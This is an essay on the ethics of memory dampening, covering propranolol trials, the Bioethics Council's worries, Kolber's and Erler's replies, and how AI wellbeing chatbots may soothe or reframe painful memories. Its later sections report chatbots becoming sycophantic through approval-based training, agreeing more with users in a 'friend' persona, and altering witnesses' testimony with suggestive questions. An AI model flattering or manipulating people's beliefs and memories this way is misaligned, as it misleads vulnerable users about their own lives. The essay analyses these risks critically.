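# Memory Dampening Ethics and AI Systems That Manage User Wellbeing

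## What memory dampening is and how the dispute began

Memory dampening, which some authors call memory blunting, means weakening the emotional force of a memory while leaving its facts largely intact. A man who survived a car crash would still know that the other driver ran a red light and that his passenger died, but he would no longer sweat and shake at the thought of it. Psychiatrists began attempting it around the turn of the century by giving propranolol, a cheap and long-established heart drug, to people who had just come through a traumatic event. They hoped to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on constant alert.

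Bioethicists have disputed the use of memory-dampening drugs since the President's Council on Bioethics warned the American public about them in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). Some of the same questions now apply to AI chatbots, which the Council did not discuss. People take their grief, guilt and anger to chatbots, and a chatbot's reply can change how a painful event feels. But the dispute began over a drug, and it is easier to follow if one knows roughly what that drug can do.

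### How emotion strengthens a memory

In the hours after an event, the brain stabilises its memory of what happened. Hormones can strengthen or weaken the memory during this process, which is called consolidation. Much of the evidence comes from rats. Cahill and McGaugh (1998), in *Mechanisms of emotional arousal and lasting declarative memory*, review experiments in which researchers trained animals with a foot shock and then injected them with adrenaline. The injection improved the animals' memory of the training, but only if it came soon afterwards, when their own bodies would have been releasing the hormone.

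The effect depends on the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in the temporal lobe. A shock releases noradrenaline, a close relative of adrenaline, inside the amygdala. When researchers damaged the amygdala, or infused it with a drug that blocks the receptors for these hormones, stress hormones no longer improved memory. But the memory itself seems to be stored elsewhere. In one experiment, rats learned one of two water-maze tasks, each of which depends on a different brain region. Infusing a stimulant into the amygdala right after training improved memory for either task, and the improvement remained even when the researchers inactivated the amygdala before the test. Cahill and McGaugh conclude that the amygdala regulates how strongly other regions store an event.

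Evidence from humans is consistent with this. Patients with damage confined to the amygdala remember ordinary material normally and react to upsetting material much as other people do, but they don't show the usual boost in later recall of it. In a brain-scanning study, activity in the right amygdala while volunteers watched disturbing films correlated at 0.93 with how much of the films they could recall three weeks later.

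Roger Pitman, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had proposed in 1989 that PTSD is this mechanism in excess. In his account, a flood of adrenaline at the time of the trauma makes the memory and the fear attached to it too strong. According to the Council, each reliving then releases more stress hormones, which may strengthen the memory again. If this is right, a drug that blocks adrenaline's receptors soon enough should help. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, blocks the beta-adrenergic receptors and, unlike some related drugs, passes easily from the blood into the brain.

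### The slide story and the emergency room

Larry Cahill and colleagues tried the idea on healthy young adults in 1994. O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues (1999), in *Stimulation of the noradrenergic system enhances and blockade reduces memory...*, describe the design. Volunteers watched a series of slides with either a dull narration or a distressing one, in which a boy has a car accident, nearly dies, and surgeons reattach his feet. An hour beforehand half of them had swallowed a 40 mg capsule of propranolol and half a placebo. A week later the researchers surprised them with a memory test. Propranolol had impaired memory for the harrowing middle of the distressing story and had left memory for the dull story alone. (The Council's report has an injection and a gap of two weeks. Cahill was a co-author of the O'Carroll paper, so its version is the safer one.)

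Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. Van Stegeren, Everaerd and colleagues (1998), in *Memory for emotional events*, found the effect again with propranolol but not with nadolol, a beta-blocker that barely enters the brain, which suggests that the effect depends on receptors in the brain. O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues, in *Memory for emotional material*, ran the same comparison on 36 people and found that neither drug affected memory, though both lowered blood pressure as expected. The same team then tested a different beta-blocker, metoprolol, against placebo and against yohimbine, which stimulates the noradrenaline system. Out of the four most emotional slides, people on metoprolol recalled 2.0 on average, people on placebo 2.8 and people on yohimbine 3.3. The order matches the prediction, but the differences are small and each group had twelve people.

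All these experiments measured how much people could recall. They show that a drug can reduce the extra detail that emotion adds to a memory, but they do not show that it makes the remembered event hurt less.

Pitman, Sanders and colleagues (2002), in *Pilot Study of Secondary Prevention of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Propranolol*, came closer to that question. They recruited 41 emergency-department patients who had just experienced a traumatic event and had a heart rate of at least 80 beats per minute on arrival. About 70% had been in motor accidents. The researchers randomly assigned 18 patients to propranolol and 23 to placebo, and neither they nor the patients knew who received which. Patients took the first 40 mg dose within six hours of the event, continued four times a day for ten days, and then tapered off over nine days.

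A month later a psychologist scored their symptoms in a standard interview. The propranolol group averaged 27.6 and the placebo group 35.5 (higher is worse), a gap that chance could easily produce (p = .15, one-tailed). One propranolol patient's extreme score distorted the average, so the researchers also compared individual scores with the placebo group's median. Nine of the eleven propranolol patients who came back scored below it, a result less likely to be due to chance (p = .03). Two of those eleven had PTSD, compared with six of the 20 who returned from the placebo group, a difference that chance could also explain. By three months the averages were nearly the same, 21.1 and 20.5.

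The most interesting result came from a different test, given at three months. Patients listened to a recorded account of their own trauma and then imagined it for 30 seconds while instruments measured heart rate, sweating and facial muscle tension. Six of 14 placebo patients reacted the way people with PTSD typically do, but none of the eight propranolol patients did. This is the study's closest result to dampening proper, since these patients could recall the event without a strong physical reaction. The evidence is thin, though, because ten of the original 18 propranolol patients had left the study by then, and the reported p value of .04 is one-tailed; a two-tailed test gives .051. Pitman and colleagues said that larger studies were needed before drawing conclusions. A year later, the Council credited propranolol with a measurably lower incidence of PTSD symptoms at one month, a stronger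 claim than the average scores support.

### What later trials found

Later studies did not clearly show that propranolol prevents PTSD. A small French study of 2003 looked promising, because one of eleven patients who took the drug developed PTSD, against three of eight who did not take it. But *Propranolol and the Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Henry, Fishman and Youngner, 2007) reports that those eight had refused the drug, and people who refuse a treatment may differ from those who accept it in ways that affect the result. Murray Stein and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in which 48 injured patients at a surgical trauma centre received propranolol, the anticonvulsant gabapentin or a placebo. Neither drug did better than placebo, and *Can medications prevent PTSD in trauma victims?* (2007) says the effects were too small to suggest that a bigger sample would have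 changed the result. A further emergency-department trial, which recruited between 2004 and 2008, found calmer physical reactions only in an after-the-fact analysis of the patients who had taken their pills most faithfully.

Two reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, found no evidence that propranolol prevents PTSD. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* cites the earlier review, from 2014. *No evidence that medication can prevent PTSD in people exposed to trauma*, from the National Elf Service, reports that the pooled propranolol trials in the later review showed no effect on how many people developed PTSD or how severe it was. One subgroup, people who started the drug more than twelve hours after the trauma, did better, but this result came from a single study of 28 people and conflicts with the theory, under which earlier treatment should work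 better.

By then many researchers had moved to a second window, the period just after a memory is recalled. Recalling a settled memory can make it unstable for a while, and it then has to set again, a process known as reconsolidation. Gardner and Griffiths (2014), in *Propranolol, post-traumatic stress disorder, and intensive care*, describe the kind of experiment behind the idea. Rats learned to fear a tone that came with a shock. A day later the researchers played the tone again and immediately injected a drug that stops brain cells making new proteins. Two weeks later the rats no longer reacted with fear. The same drug had no effect without the reminder. The approach is attractive for patients because a treatment that works at recall could treat a trauma that is years old.

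Merel Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam reported such an effect in people in 2009. Volunteers learned to fear pictures of spiders, took propranolol around the time of a reminder, and afterwards no longer startled at the pictures, although they still knew that a picture had meant a shock. Newspapers announced a pill that wipes memories, but Yong (2009), in *More on propranolol*, objected that only the fear had gone. The laboratory repeated its finding several times, but later attempts failed. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, could not reproduce it with 44 participants. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* and Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, report two more failures from the same group, and *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural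 Interventions during Reconsolidation* reports one from other researchers.

Kindt's group suspects that the reminder must contain the right amount of surprise, or the memory never becomes unstable and the drug has nothing to block. They may be right. In some of the failed studies, the volunteers had also learned the fear only weakly, which makes those failures harder to interpret. But as long as researchers can tell whether a memory became unstable only by seeing whether the drug worked, they can explain away almost any failure.

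The two main trials in patients disagree. Both tested propranolol, given before six weekly sessions in which people with long-standing PTSD read aloud a written account of their trauma. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* compares them. Alain Brunet and colleagues (2018), with 60 patients, found clearly greater improvement with propranolol than with placebo. Pascal Roullet and colleagues (2021), with 66, found no difference a week after treatment. Roullet's patients spent three to ten minutes on each reading, compared with ten to twenty for Brunet's, so the reminder was weaker. It is also possible that the reading itself produces most of the improvement, since repeatedly facing a memory is an established treatment for PTSD without any drug.

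Pooling the trials has not settled the dispute. Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022) found no effect in *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo...*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol...*, favour the drug, reporting a relative risk of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93) across seven studies and 251 people. Their pooled result is hard to trust because it mixes prevention soon after a trauma with treatment years later. It also includes the French study, although they say they took only randomised trials, and a trial that compared propranolol with an antidepressant instead of a placebo. They describe Stein's trial as encouraging because symptoms in the propranolol group fell over time, but symptoms fall over time in most trauma survivors, which is why a trial needs a placebo group.

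In the most recent survey, *Therapeutic potential of propranolol in central nervous system disorders*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is not enough evidence for routine use of propranolol against traumatic memories. That seems right. The drug has been adequately tested as a preventive given after a trauma and has not shown a benefit. Whether it can help people recall and reset an old memory is still an open question, but the positive findings have replicated poorly. Clinicians continue to use it this way. *Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome*, a pilot study from January 2026, uses a trademarked version of the six-session treatment, with a dose about 75 minutes before each reading.

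### Dampening, erasure and false content

*Memory Modification and Authenticity* (Leuenberger, 2022) distinguishes several things a drug or therapy might do to a memory, which films and newspapers tend to conflate. Dampening lowers a memory's emotional impact. Erasure removes all or part of what a person remembers of an event. Editing replaces parts of a memory or adds new ones, and these may be false.

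A common example in this literature is Liz, who was bullied by other children at school. After dampening, she would remember who bullied her, where it happened, and that it made her miserable, but remembering it would no longer bring the misery back. After erasure, she would not remember the bullying at all. After editing, she might remember a friend who stood up for her but never existed. Only editing implants a false belief, although erasure can also leave her with a false picture of her childhood.

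These distinctions are less clear in practice. Cahill's volunteers lost factual details of the story. Henry and colleagues concede that several laboratory studies show some weakening of memory beyond the emotion, and that nobody knows how much this matters, but they are reassured that tens of millions of heart patients have used propranolol without reports of severe memory trouble. It is also unclear what it is like to recall a dampened memory. Leuenberger points out that a drug might take away the returning feeling, the mental picture, or even the knowledge of how one felt at the time, and losing that knowledge would be a small erasure. She describes a patient, R.B., who after an accident could still recall and picture scenes from his student days but had lost the sense that the memories were his, and felt as if someone else had described them to him.

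Therapy can also blur the line between dampening a memory and changing it. *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD* describes a 49-year-old who had served in Bosnia and had felt guilty for years about leaving behind a fellow soldier who had been shot in the head. In the session he imagined apologising to the man. He also relived a moment when a comrade had stopped him firing on an enemy vehicle, but this time he imagined shooting. Then he took 40 mg of propranolol. A week later his nightmares had stopped and his guilt was completely gone. This counts as dampening because he still knew what had really happened, but the treatment used imagined events. This was one case in a study without a control group, so we cannot tell from it what the drug contributed.

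### The dispute from 2003 to 2008

In October 2003, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush, published a report that discussed memory drugs in a chapter called "Happy Souls". The chapter opens with Macbeth asking a doctor to remove a deep-rooted sorrow from his wife's memory. The council accepted that such drugs could greatly help people crippled by trauma, but feared that wider use would weaken the connection between people's feelings and their actions and experiences, and with it their identity. It had read Pitman's pilot study and regarded propranolol as a weak precursor of stronger drugs.

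The fullest early reply came from Kolber (2006), a law professor, in *Therapeutic Forgetting*, published in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*. He argued that many of the Council's worries rest on an unjustified preference for the mind's natural workings, and that people have a "freedom of memory" which may call for regulation but rules out sweeping restrictions. He also raised the problem that a court may need a crime victim's memory intact as evidence. A year later, Henry and colleagues argued that informed consent is enough to make research on propranolol ethical, and that the more immediate danger is drug companies selling a cure for ordinary bad memories. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, held that individuals may decide whether to modify a memory, as long as doing so does not harm them or others in certain ways and they have no duty to keep it.

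Both camps wrote when propranolol looked more effective than it does now. Henry and colleagues called it efficacious in their abstract, though the body of the article says only that two small studies suggest it may be. The disappointing trials since then weaken any case for handing out the drug in emergency rooms. They weaken the ethical argument much less, since it was always about what people should do with a means of dampening that works.

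### Wellbeing assistants and training on approval

A wellbeing assistant is any AI system designed or used to change how its user feels. Examples include companion apps that play a friend or partner and journaling tools that respond to the user's daily entries. A general chatbot also counts when someone uses it for comfort.

Such a system starts as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. That alone does not make it helpful or polite, so developers train it further on people's judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers build a second program, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. They fit the scores so that

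P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean raters have an even chance of choosing A, and a one-point lead means they should choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies earn higher scores. Some also use ratings from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The weakness of this method is that raters can approve of replies that are false. People tend to like hearing that they are right, and a rater often cannot check whether they are. If raters prefer the more flattering of two replies just six times in ten, the reward model will score flattery about 0.4 points higher, and training a chatbot to raise its score then favors flattering far more often than six times in ten. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which slows this effect but does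 not remove the pressure to flatter. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when the facts do not warrant it.

Developers know about the problem and work against it, for example by instructing raters to reward candour and by using other AI models to grade replies against written principles. In mathematics and programming they have a better method, which is to base the reward on a computer's check of the answer. When a woman tells a chatbot that she is ashamed of how she spoke to her dying father, no test can establish whether the shame is deserved. The chatbot has only her side of the story, and if she rates the reply at all, she will probably do so within a minute of reading it.

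## Changing feelings by drug and by conversation

Suppose the woman who was ashamed of how she spoke to her dying father feels better about it a week later, either because she took a pill that dulls the memory or because she talked it over with a chatbot. If all that matters is how much the memory still hurts, bioethicists' arguments about the pill should apply to the chatbot too. Those arguments apply only in part if it also matters how the change came about.

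Hardly anyone seems to have published a direct comparison of changing feelings by drug and by conversation. The bioethicists who wrote about memory dampening had drugs in mind, and researchers who test chatbots on distressed people mostly measure whether the distress falls. The closest trial tested a chatbot for people getting over a breakup. Its design borrows from the theory behind the later propranolol studies, but it does not discuss the ethics of dampening. The bioethicists did not apply their arguments to chatbots, so anyone who does is making their own inference.

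### Kolber's planet Dearth

Kolber thinks the means do not matter. He sees the Council's preference for the mind's natural workings as largely a preference for what we already have, a mistake usually called status quo bias.

Kolber considers two defences of the preference. The first is that evolution has already struck the best balance between remembering and forgetting, so a drug would probably upset it. He grants that this is a reason to be sceptical of any particular drug. But modern life is very different from the conditions in which people evolved, and people differ in how well they remember and how easily trauma overwhelms them, so it is unlikely that everyone already has the best balance. The second defence is that we owe some respect to what nature gives us. The Council admitted that nature also gives us smallpox and malaria, and Kolber objects that it offered no principle for deciding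 which of the things nature gives us we should accept.

To bring out the bias, Kolber imagines a planet called Dearth, whose people are much like us but suffer less from traumatic memories. Their government holds hearings on a drug that would make such memories as vivid and lasting as ours. The drug might in some sense enrich their lives, but most of us would say that nobody should force a Dearthling to take it after a car crash and risk lasting distress. A human who has just been in the same crash runs the same risk, but could avoid it by taking a pill. The only difference Kolber sees is that the human has to take a pill to avoid the distress, while the Dearthling has to leave one alone. If we let the Dearthling avoid the bad outcome, we should let the human avoid it too, or our objection starts to look like "an unprincipled taboo on pill taking".

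Kolber rejects the objection that humans ought to face trauma in the human way. He argues that some humans are already like Dearthlings. One sister may get over an assault quickly while the other develops PTSD, and we can't appeal to human nature to decide which of them to copy. The Council was also happy for people to change their response to trauma by old-fashioned means, and Kolber sees no reason to care which method someone uses if both lead to the same result.

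The Dearth story is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that taking the pill is wise. Kolber himself says that with so few facts it is hard to know what Dearthlings ought to do. The story also supports his claim about method less than it seems to, because it compares taking a pill with not taking one, and nobody on Dearth gets over anything by thinking it through. He makes the further claim that a drug and a change of mind are morally alike, but defends it only briefly. He says that if a drug does not lead to the same end point as other methods, that counts against that imperfect drug and not against dampening in general.

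Whether a drug and a conversation reach the same end point depends on what we include in it. Consider a driver who comes to see in conversation that he could not have braked in time. He can say why he is at peace, and he would lose that peace if a mechanic told him that his brakes were worn. A perfect dampening drug could make him equally calm without any such belief, and then the mechanic's news might not disturb him at all. The two methods therefore reach the same end point if we count only how calm he feels, but not if we also count his reasons for feeling calm. Kolber could fairly reply that the drug need not stop the driver from thinking. He suggests that it might let someone come to terms with an event in two years instead of ten.

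### Erler's mantras

The philosopher Alexandre Erler instead draws the line based on authenticity. In his version of Liz's case, she is by nature slow to forgive serious mistreatment, which is one reasonable way to respond. Dampening her memory of the bullying would lead her to forgive the bullies unconditionally, and Erler thinks she would be giving up a part of herself worth keeping.

He denies, though, that the drug itself is the problem. Suppose Liz could blunt her memories in exactly the same way by repeating positive mantras every day. If the mantras wore down the emotional force of the memories directly, without first appealing to her reason or changing any of her beliefs, Erler says that all his remarks about the drug would still hold.

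So Erler agrees with Kolber that it doesn't matter whether a chemical produces the change, but unlike Kolber, he cares whether the change goes through the person's own judgment. He suggests that Liz could instead come to see herself as a survivor who overcame great hardship, and enjoy the contrast with her present life. That would also change how she feels about the past, but through a thought about her life that she can examine and reject.

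Erler does not discuss chatbots, but because mantras are words, his example extends easily to an app that sends Liz a soothing message every morning. It extends less well to feelings that already don't respond to reasons. A veteran who dives to the ground when a car backfires knows that nobody is shooting, so a drug that calmed him would not bypass his judgment. Kolber makes the related point that such overreactions are themselves out of touch with reality.

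### Reassurance and reappraisal

Erler's example suggests a distinction between reassurance and reappraisal. Reassurance eases a feeling through repetition, warmth or distraction. Reappraisal gives the person reasons to see the event differently, and they can check those reasons. (Psychologists use "reappraisal" more broadly, for any change in the meaning someone gives to an event.)

The grieving woman might tell a chatbot that she snapped at her father two days before he died. It could reply that she was a devoted daughter, that he surely knew how much she loved him, and that she should be gentle with herself tonight. Or it could pick up on two things she mentioned in passing, that she had not slept for two nights and that he asked for her by name the next morning. It could then ask whether he would have asked for her if he had taken her words to heart, and whether anyone else was in the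 room.

Either reply may help her sleep. After the reply about the next morning, she can call her brother and ask what their father said once she had left. She cannot test "he surely knew" in the same way, because the chatbot never met her father and has no evidence for the claim. Calling her brother carries a risk that reassurance does not, since he may tell her that their father was hurt.

In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar contrast on 389 adults, most of them students. Each participant imagined an everyday setback, such as a friend not answering a message, and a gloomy thought about it. They then read one reply that the researchers had drafted with a chatbot and edited. The comforting replies used sentences like "It is understandable to feel upset after a setback." The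 questioning replies asked what evidence supported the thought and what pointed to another explanation. Combined replies did both, and neutral ones made general remarks about stress. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Fall in belief in the gloomy thought | Fall in negative feeling | How pushy the reply felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Comforting | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 |
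| Questioning | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 |

Comforting replies improved people's feelings more than questions did, but questions weakened the belief more. Comfort still weakened the belief about twice as much as the neutral reply did, even though it offered no evidence against the belief, so kind words seem able to change what people think is true. This is close to what Erler had in mind, unless hearing that a reaction is normal counts as a small reason to doubt the belief. The setbacks were imaginary and everyone read a single reply, so the experiment doesn't show how long these effects last.

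The combined replies did best on belief, which suggests that reassurance and reappraisal can work together. Someone who feels less attacked may be readier to look at the evidence. In ordinary use, replies usually contain both. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and used two other models to score the replies. Each type of soothing they looked for appeared in at least 80% of replies, and each type of reframing in at least 68%. Asking which parts of a reply reassure and which give reasons therefore makes more sense than sorting whole chatbots into two kinds.

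### What AI reframing does to people

Several teams have built tools that help people put negative thoughts less bleakly. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues built one from 600 examples by practitioners and tested it with over 2,000 visitors to a mental health website (*Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, 2023). People preferred empathic or specific suggestions to very positive ones.

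*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) describes a fuller version that the same team then put on the website. A visitor typed in a thought such as "I'll never complete my PhD", described the situation, and rated the strength of the feeling from 1 to 10. GPT-3, an early language model, listed thinking errors the thought might contain, such as expecting the worst. The visitor picked the ones that seemed right. The model then offered several rewordings, which the visitor could choose from, edit or ignore. This comes fairly close to reappraisal in the narrow sense, because users saw the possible errors the model listed and could disagree.

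Of 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 15,531 finished. Among 1,922 whose feelings the researchers compared before and after using the tool, 68% felt the emotion less strongly, 25% felt no change and 8% felt worse. We don't know how many would have calmed down without it, since this comparison had no control group.

People who arrived very upset (above 7 out of 10) improved by 2.13 points on average, compared with 0.95 for the others. Yet they believed their new thought less than the others did and found it less helpful, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the relief came only from accepting better reasons. The larger improvement may be partly because strong feelings have more room to decrease, but some of the relief also seems to have come from something other than the reasons.

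A tool can also reframe a thought without showing its reasons. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then identified distorted thoughts, challenged them and rewrote the story in the first person, but participants saw only the rewritten story. On average, the strength of their feelings fell by 1.39 points out of ten, and their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 on a five-point scale. One woman complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". A man whose visa kept him from visiting his family could test the advice to find ways to stay connected against his own situation, and he dismissed it as "empty talk". Others accepted the new version more easily because the first person made it feel like it was "really coming from me". In those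 cases, the tool may be working more like a mantra than its designers intended.

The breakup chatbot is the closest to the drug research. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, based it on reconsolidation theory. In about twenty minutes, the chatbot gets users to tell the story of the breakup, looks for a belief such as "I'm not good enough", weighs the evidence for it, and asks "what if" questions that point to other explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to questionnaires alone. A week later, among the 171 who answered again, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the questionnaire group. After a month it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how much people eventually recovered.

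Menzel and colleagues cannot say whether the chatbot altered the memory itself or helped people reinterpret it. People who reported a sudden insight improved more, but insight accounted for only about a third of the effect. The comparison group had no conversation, so the rest could come from attention, sympathy or the chance to tell the story. The chatbot also could not always know whether an insight was right, because it heard only one side. One participant concluded that they had been carrying the blame when in fact "I was failed by someone I trusted", which may well be true.

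Other trials leave the same uncertainty. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a structured therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT both reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks compared with no treatment. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether such gains come from validation, coping advice or something else. The answer matters to anyone who cares how a feeling changes, but measuring only relief cannot provide it.

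### Where the comparison breaks down

Even when a chatbot merely soothes, people can use it more freely than a drug, and this matters ethically. Pitman's patients took propranolol for less than three weeks. Kolber relies on such limits when he answers the worry that people will dampen every disappointment. He says that few people are often in crashes or suffer violent crimes, and that prescription rules can usually deal with overuse. He concedes that the Council's fear is more plausible for someone who frequently dampens memories of comparatively small things. People can use a chatbot this way every evening, after a curt message or a dull meeting, without a prescription. By Kolber's own reasoning, the Council has a stronger case on this point against chatbots than against the drug.

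Kolber also trusts patients and their doctors to decide together when to dampen a memory. Drug companies want to sell pills, but a doctor with duties to the patient stands between the company and the person in distress. A chatbot's user usually deals directly with the company's product, and a company that profits from use has a reason to favour replies that please people immediately.

A chatbot also adapts to its user, whereas propranolol blocks the same receptors whatever the patient believes. When Chi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a close friend, it agreed more with the poster's account of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing them. When they told it to answer as a licensed therapist, it did the reverse. These shifts were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Posters who vented also got more agreement than those who asked for advice. The researchers scored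 only first replies and did not measure anyone's feelings. But if the pattern holds in longer conversations, people who arrive angry will get more confirmation than people who arrive unsure. Chatbots can also change what people remember. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which chatbots altered witnesses' testimony by slipping suggestions into their questions.

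Finally, a patient who takes a pill for a bad memory knows they are taking something. A man who asks a chatbot to help him word an email about a quarrel may get comfort he did not ask for, in a style the developer chose. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, an instruction of two short sentences changed the style, and a company could add such an instruction without users seeing it. Users might not notice the effect either. Ninety-four American adults rated the friend, therapist and default replies about equally helpful. They also caught only 18 of 30 instances of agreement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They were judging replies to other people's troubles, and agreement may be harder to notice when the reply agrees with you.

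Conversation has one advantage over a drug: people can argue with it. They can ask a chatbot for its reasons, point out what it has misunderstood, or cross out a sentence, as several of Yang and colleagues' participants did. This helps most with reappraisal, which offers reasons they can dispute, and less with reassurance, because there is little to dispute in being told that one's feelings are understandable.

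## Truthful memory

People must remember an event reasonably well to argue with a chatbot about its meaning. The President's Council on Bioethics feared that memory-dampening drugs would leave people with a false understanding of their own past, and gave the example of a man who witnesses a murder.

### The murder witness

A man who witnesses a murder is afraid that images of it will haunt him, so he immediately takes propranolol or some stronger successor. The drug makes his brain store the murder as an ordinary event with no particular emotion attached. When someone asks him about it later, he might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible."

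The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. The feelings we have when we remember an event partly shape our opinion of what it meant.
2. The drug lets the witness remember the murder without pain, and perhaps without any feeling at all.
3. He may therefore come to think of the murder as more tolerable than it was.
4. The murder really was terrible, so this opinion would be false.
5. It is bad for people to hold false opinions about important events in their lives, even when the truth hurts more.

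The Council presents the third step only as a risk. It hardly argues for the fifth step, although much of the chapter depends on that step. It accepts that some memories are painful enough to ruin a life, but it worries that relieving people of that pain could make them "live falsely".

The Council also claims that dampening would make people forget facts. If emotion strengthens memory, a drug that weakens the emotion should weaken the recollection too. The witness might then forget what the killer was wearing, which matters if there is a trial. Kolber quotes a letter from a mother who watched her two teenage sons die after a speeding patrol car struck their car. She wanted to keep every detail, for the manslaughter trial and for her own sake, and she would not risk losing any good memory of her sons along with the bad ones.

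Either claim could be true without the other. The witness could describe the murder perfectly in court and no longer think it mattered much, or he could forget the killer's jacket and stay horrified for the rest of his life. Cahill's volunteers lost details of the slide story, but other methods may do less damage to factual memory. In *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion*, people who had watched a house fire felt better after an unrelated virtual-reality experience, and their memory of the fire was not measurably less accurate, though the researchers concede that their memory test may not have been the best one. Even a drug that preserved every fact would not answer the claim about significance, because the drug's purpose is to remove the feeling.

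The weakest part of that claim is the inference from a missing feeling to a false opinion. Kindt's volunteers lost their fear of the spider pictures without forgetting the shocks. A homicide detective may feel very little at her fortieth crime scene and still work all night to find the killer. In *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, Erler (2022) holds that even if a treatment removed a learned fear completely, the facts and the person's own moral sense would often be enough to bring painful feelings back.

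Still, the Council's first step has some support. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, kind words weakened a gloomy belief without offering any evidence against it, so a drug that takes away the horror of a murder might also make someone judge it less harshly. The propranolol trials cannot show whether this happens, because they measured symptoms and physical reactions.

### Kolber's replies

Kolber objects that the Council never explains what makes a remembered life truthful. Memories fade at different rates, and people mostly reconstruct the past rather than replay it. The Council itself admits that people edit their memories of traumatic events, and sometimes distort them to make them bearable. Nobody worries that such people have lost touch with their real selves, so Kolber sees no reason to worry when a drug does some of the editing.

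The Council did not think that undrugged memory was a perfect record, so this reply is weaker against its position. It wrote that memory deletes and rearranges, but added that the memories themselves limit how much we can rewrite. A drug might loosen those limits, and the errors a witness already makes are hardly a reason to allow more.

Kolber's stronger point is that traumatised people's overreactions are themselves out of touch with reality. If a woman panics at every car horn for years after a crash, a concern for truthfulness counts in favour of the drug.

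Kolber also doubts that the truth is always worth having. On average, people rate themselves as friendlier, better at driving and quicker to recover from illness than they are, and psychologists have linked these positive illusions to happiness, persistence and care for others. Kolber imagines a pill that removes them. People who took it would see themselves more accurately but lose a characteristically human way of seeing things, and he thinks one could call either life the more genuine one. The illusions he lists are mostly mild, though, and a man who overrates his driving may crash because he chose to drive home exhausted. If some illusions are useful, then knowing the truth can sometimes do more harm than good, but it doesn't follow that truth has no value. Kolber grants that committing ourselves firmly to reality is a good general strategy.

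His last example comes from Michael Sandel, then a member of the Council, who had heard at a childbirth class that women's memory of labour pain fades naturally, which makes them readier to have another child. Kolber expects that most people would not mind this, even if it made the memory less accurate. He reports in a footnote that there is little evidence for the story. But a mother whose memory had faded might underestimate the pain when deciding on a second child, and if we don't mind that, it may be because we are glad of the children.

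### How much truthfulness is worth

Erler accepts more of this than the Council would. He uses "truthful living" mainly to mean having reasonably accurate beliefs about oneself and one's circumstances, including the significant parts of one's past. He thinks truthful living is a reason not to erase a memory, but that other reasons, such as relief from PTSD, can outweigh it. He criticizes erasure and implanted memories, not dampening. The Council's witness lives untruthfully by Erler's definition only if the drug changes the witness's beliefs about the murder.

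Some critics say that memory is too unreliable to be worth protecting. Two of them claim that we accurately remember only about 30% of events such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Erler checks this figure against a well-known study of how people recalled hearing about the explosion. After two and a half years, their average accuracy was 2.95 out of 7, or about 42%. A study of memories of 11 September 2001 found about 70% after three years. Even an accuracy of 40% would more plausibly mean that a typical memory is partly right, not that six memories in ten are false. The part people get right is probably the most important, because they remember the gist of an experience better than its details.

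Erler borrows a case from the philosopher Walter Glannon to show how other considerations can outweigh truthfulness. A young scientist makes a serious factual error in a conference talk and cannot answer the experts who point it out. Suppose that keeping the memory will drive him to do important work, while erasing it will let him live more calmly but achieve less. Erler thinks that keeping the memory would be better but that erasing it would not be wrong, at least if the scientist did it only once. Replacing it with the memory of a triumph would be riskier, because colleagues who had heard the talk might conclude that he did not understand the standards of his own field.

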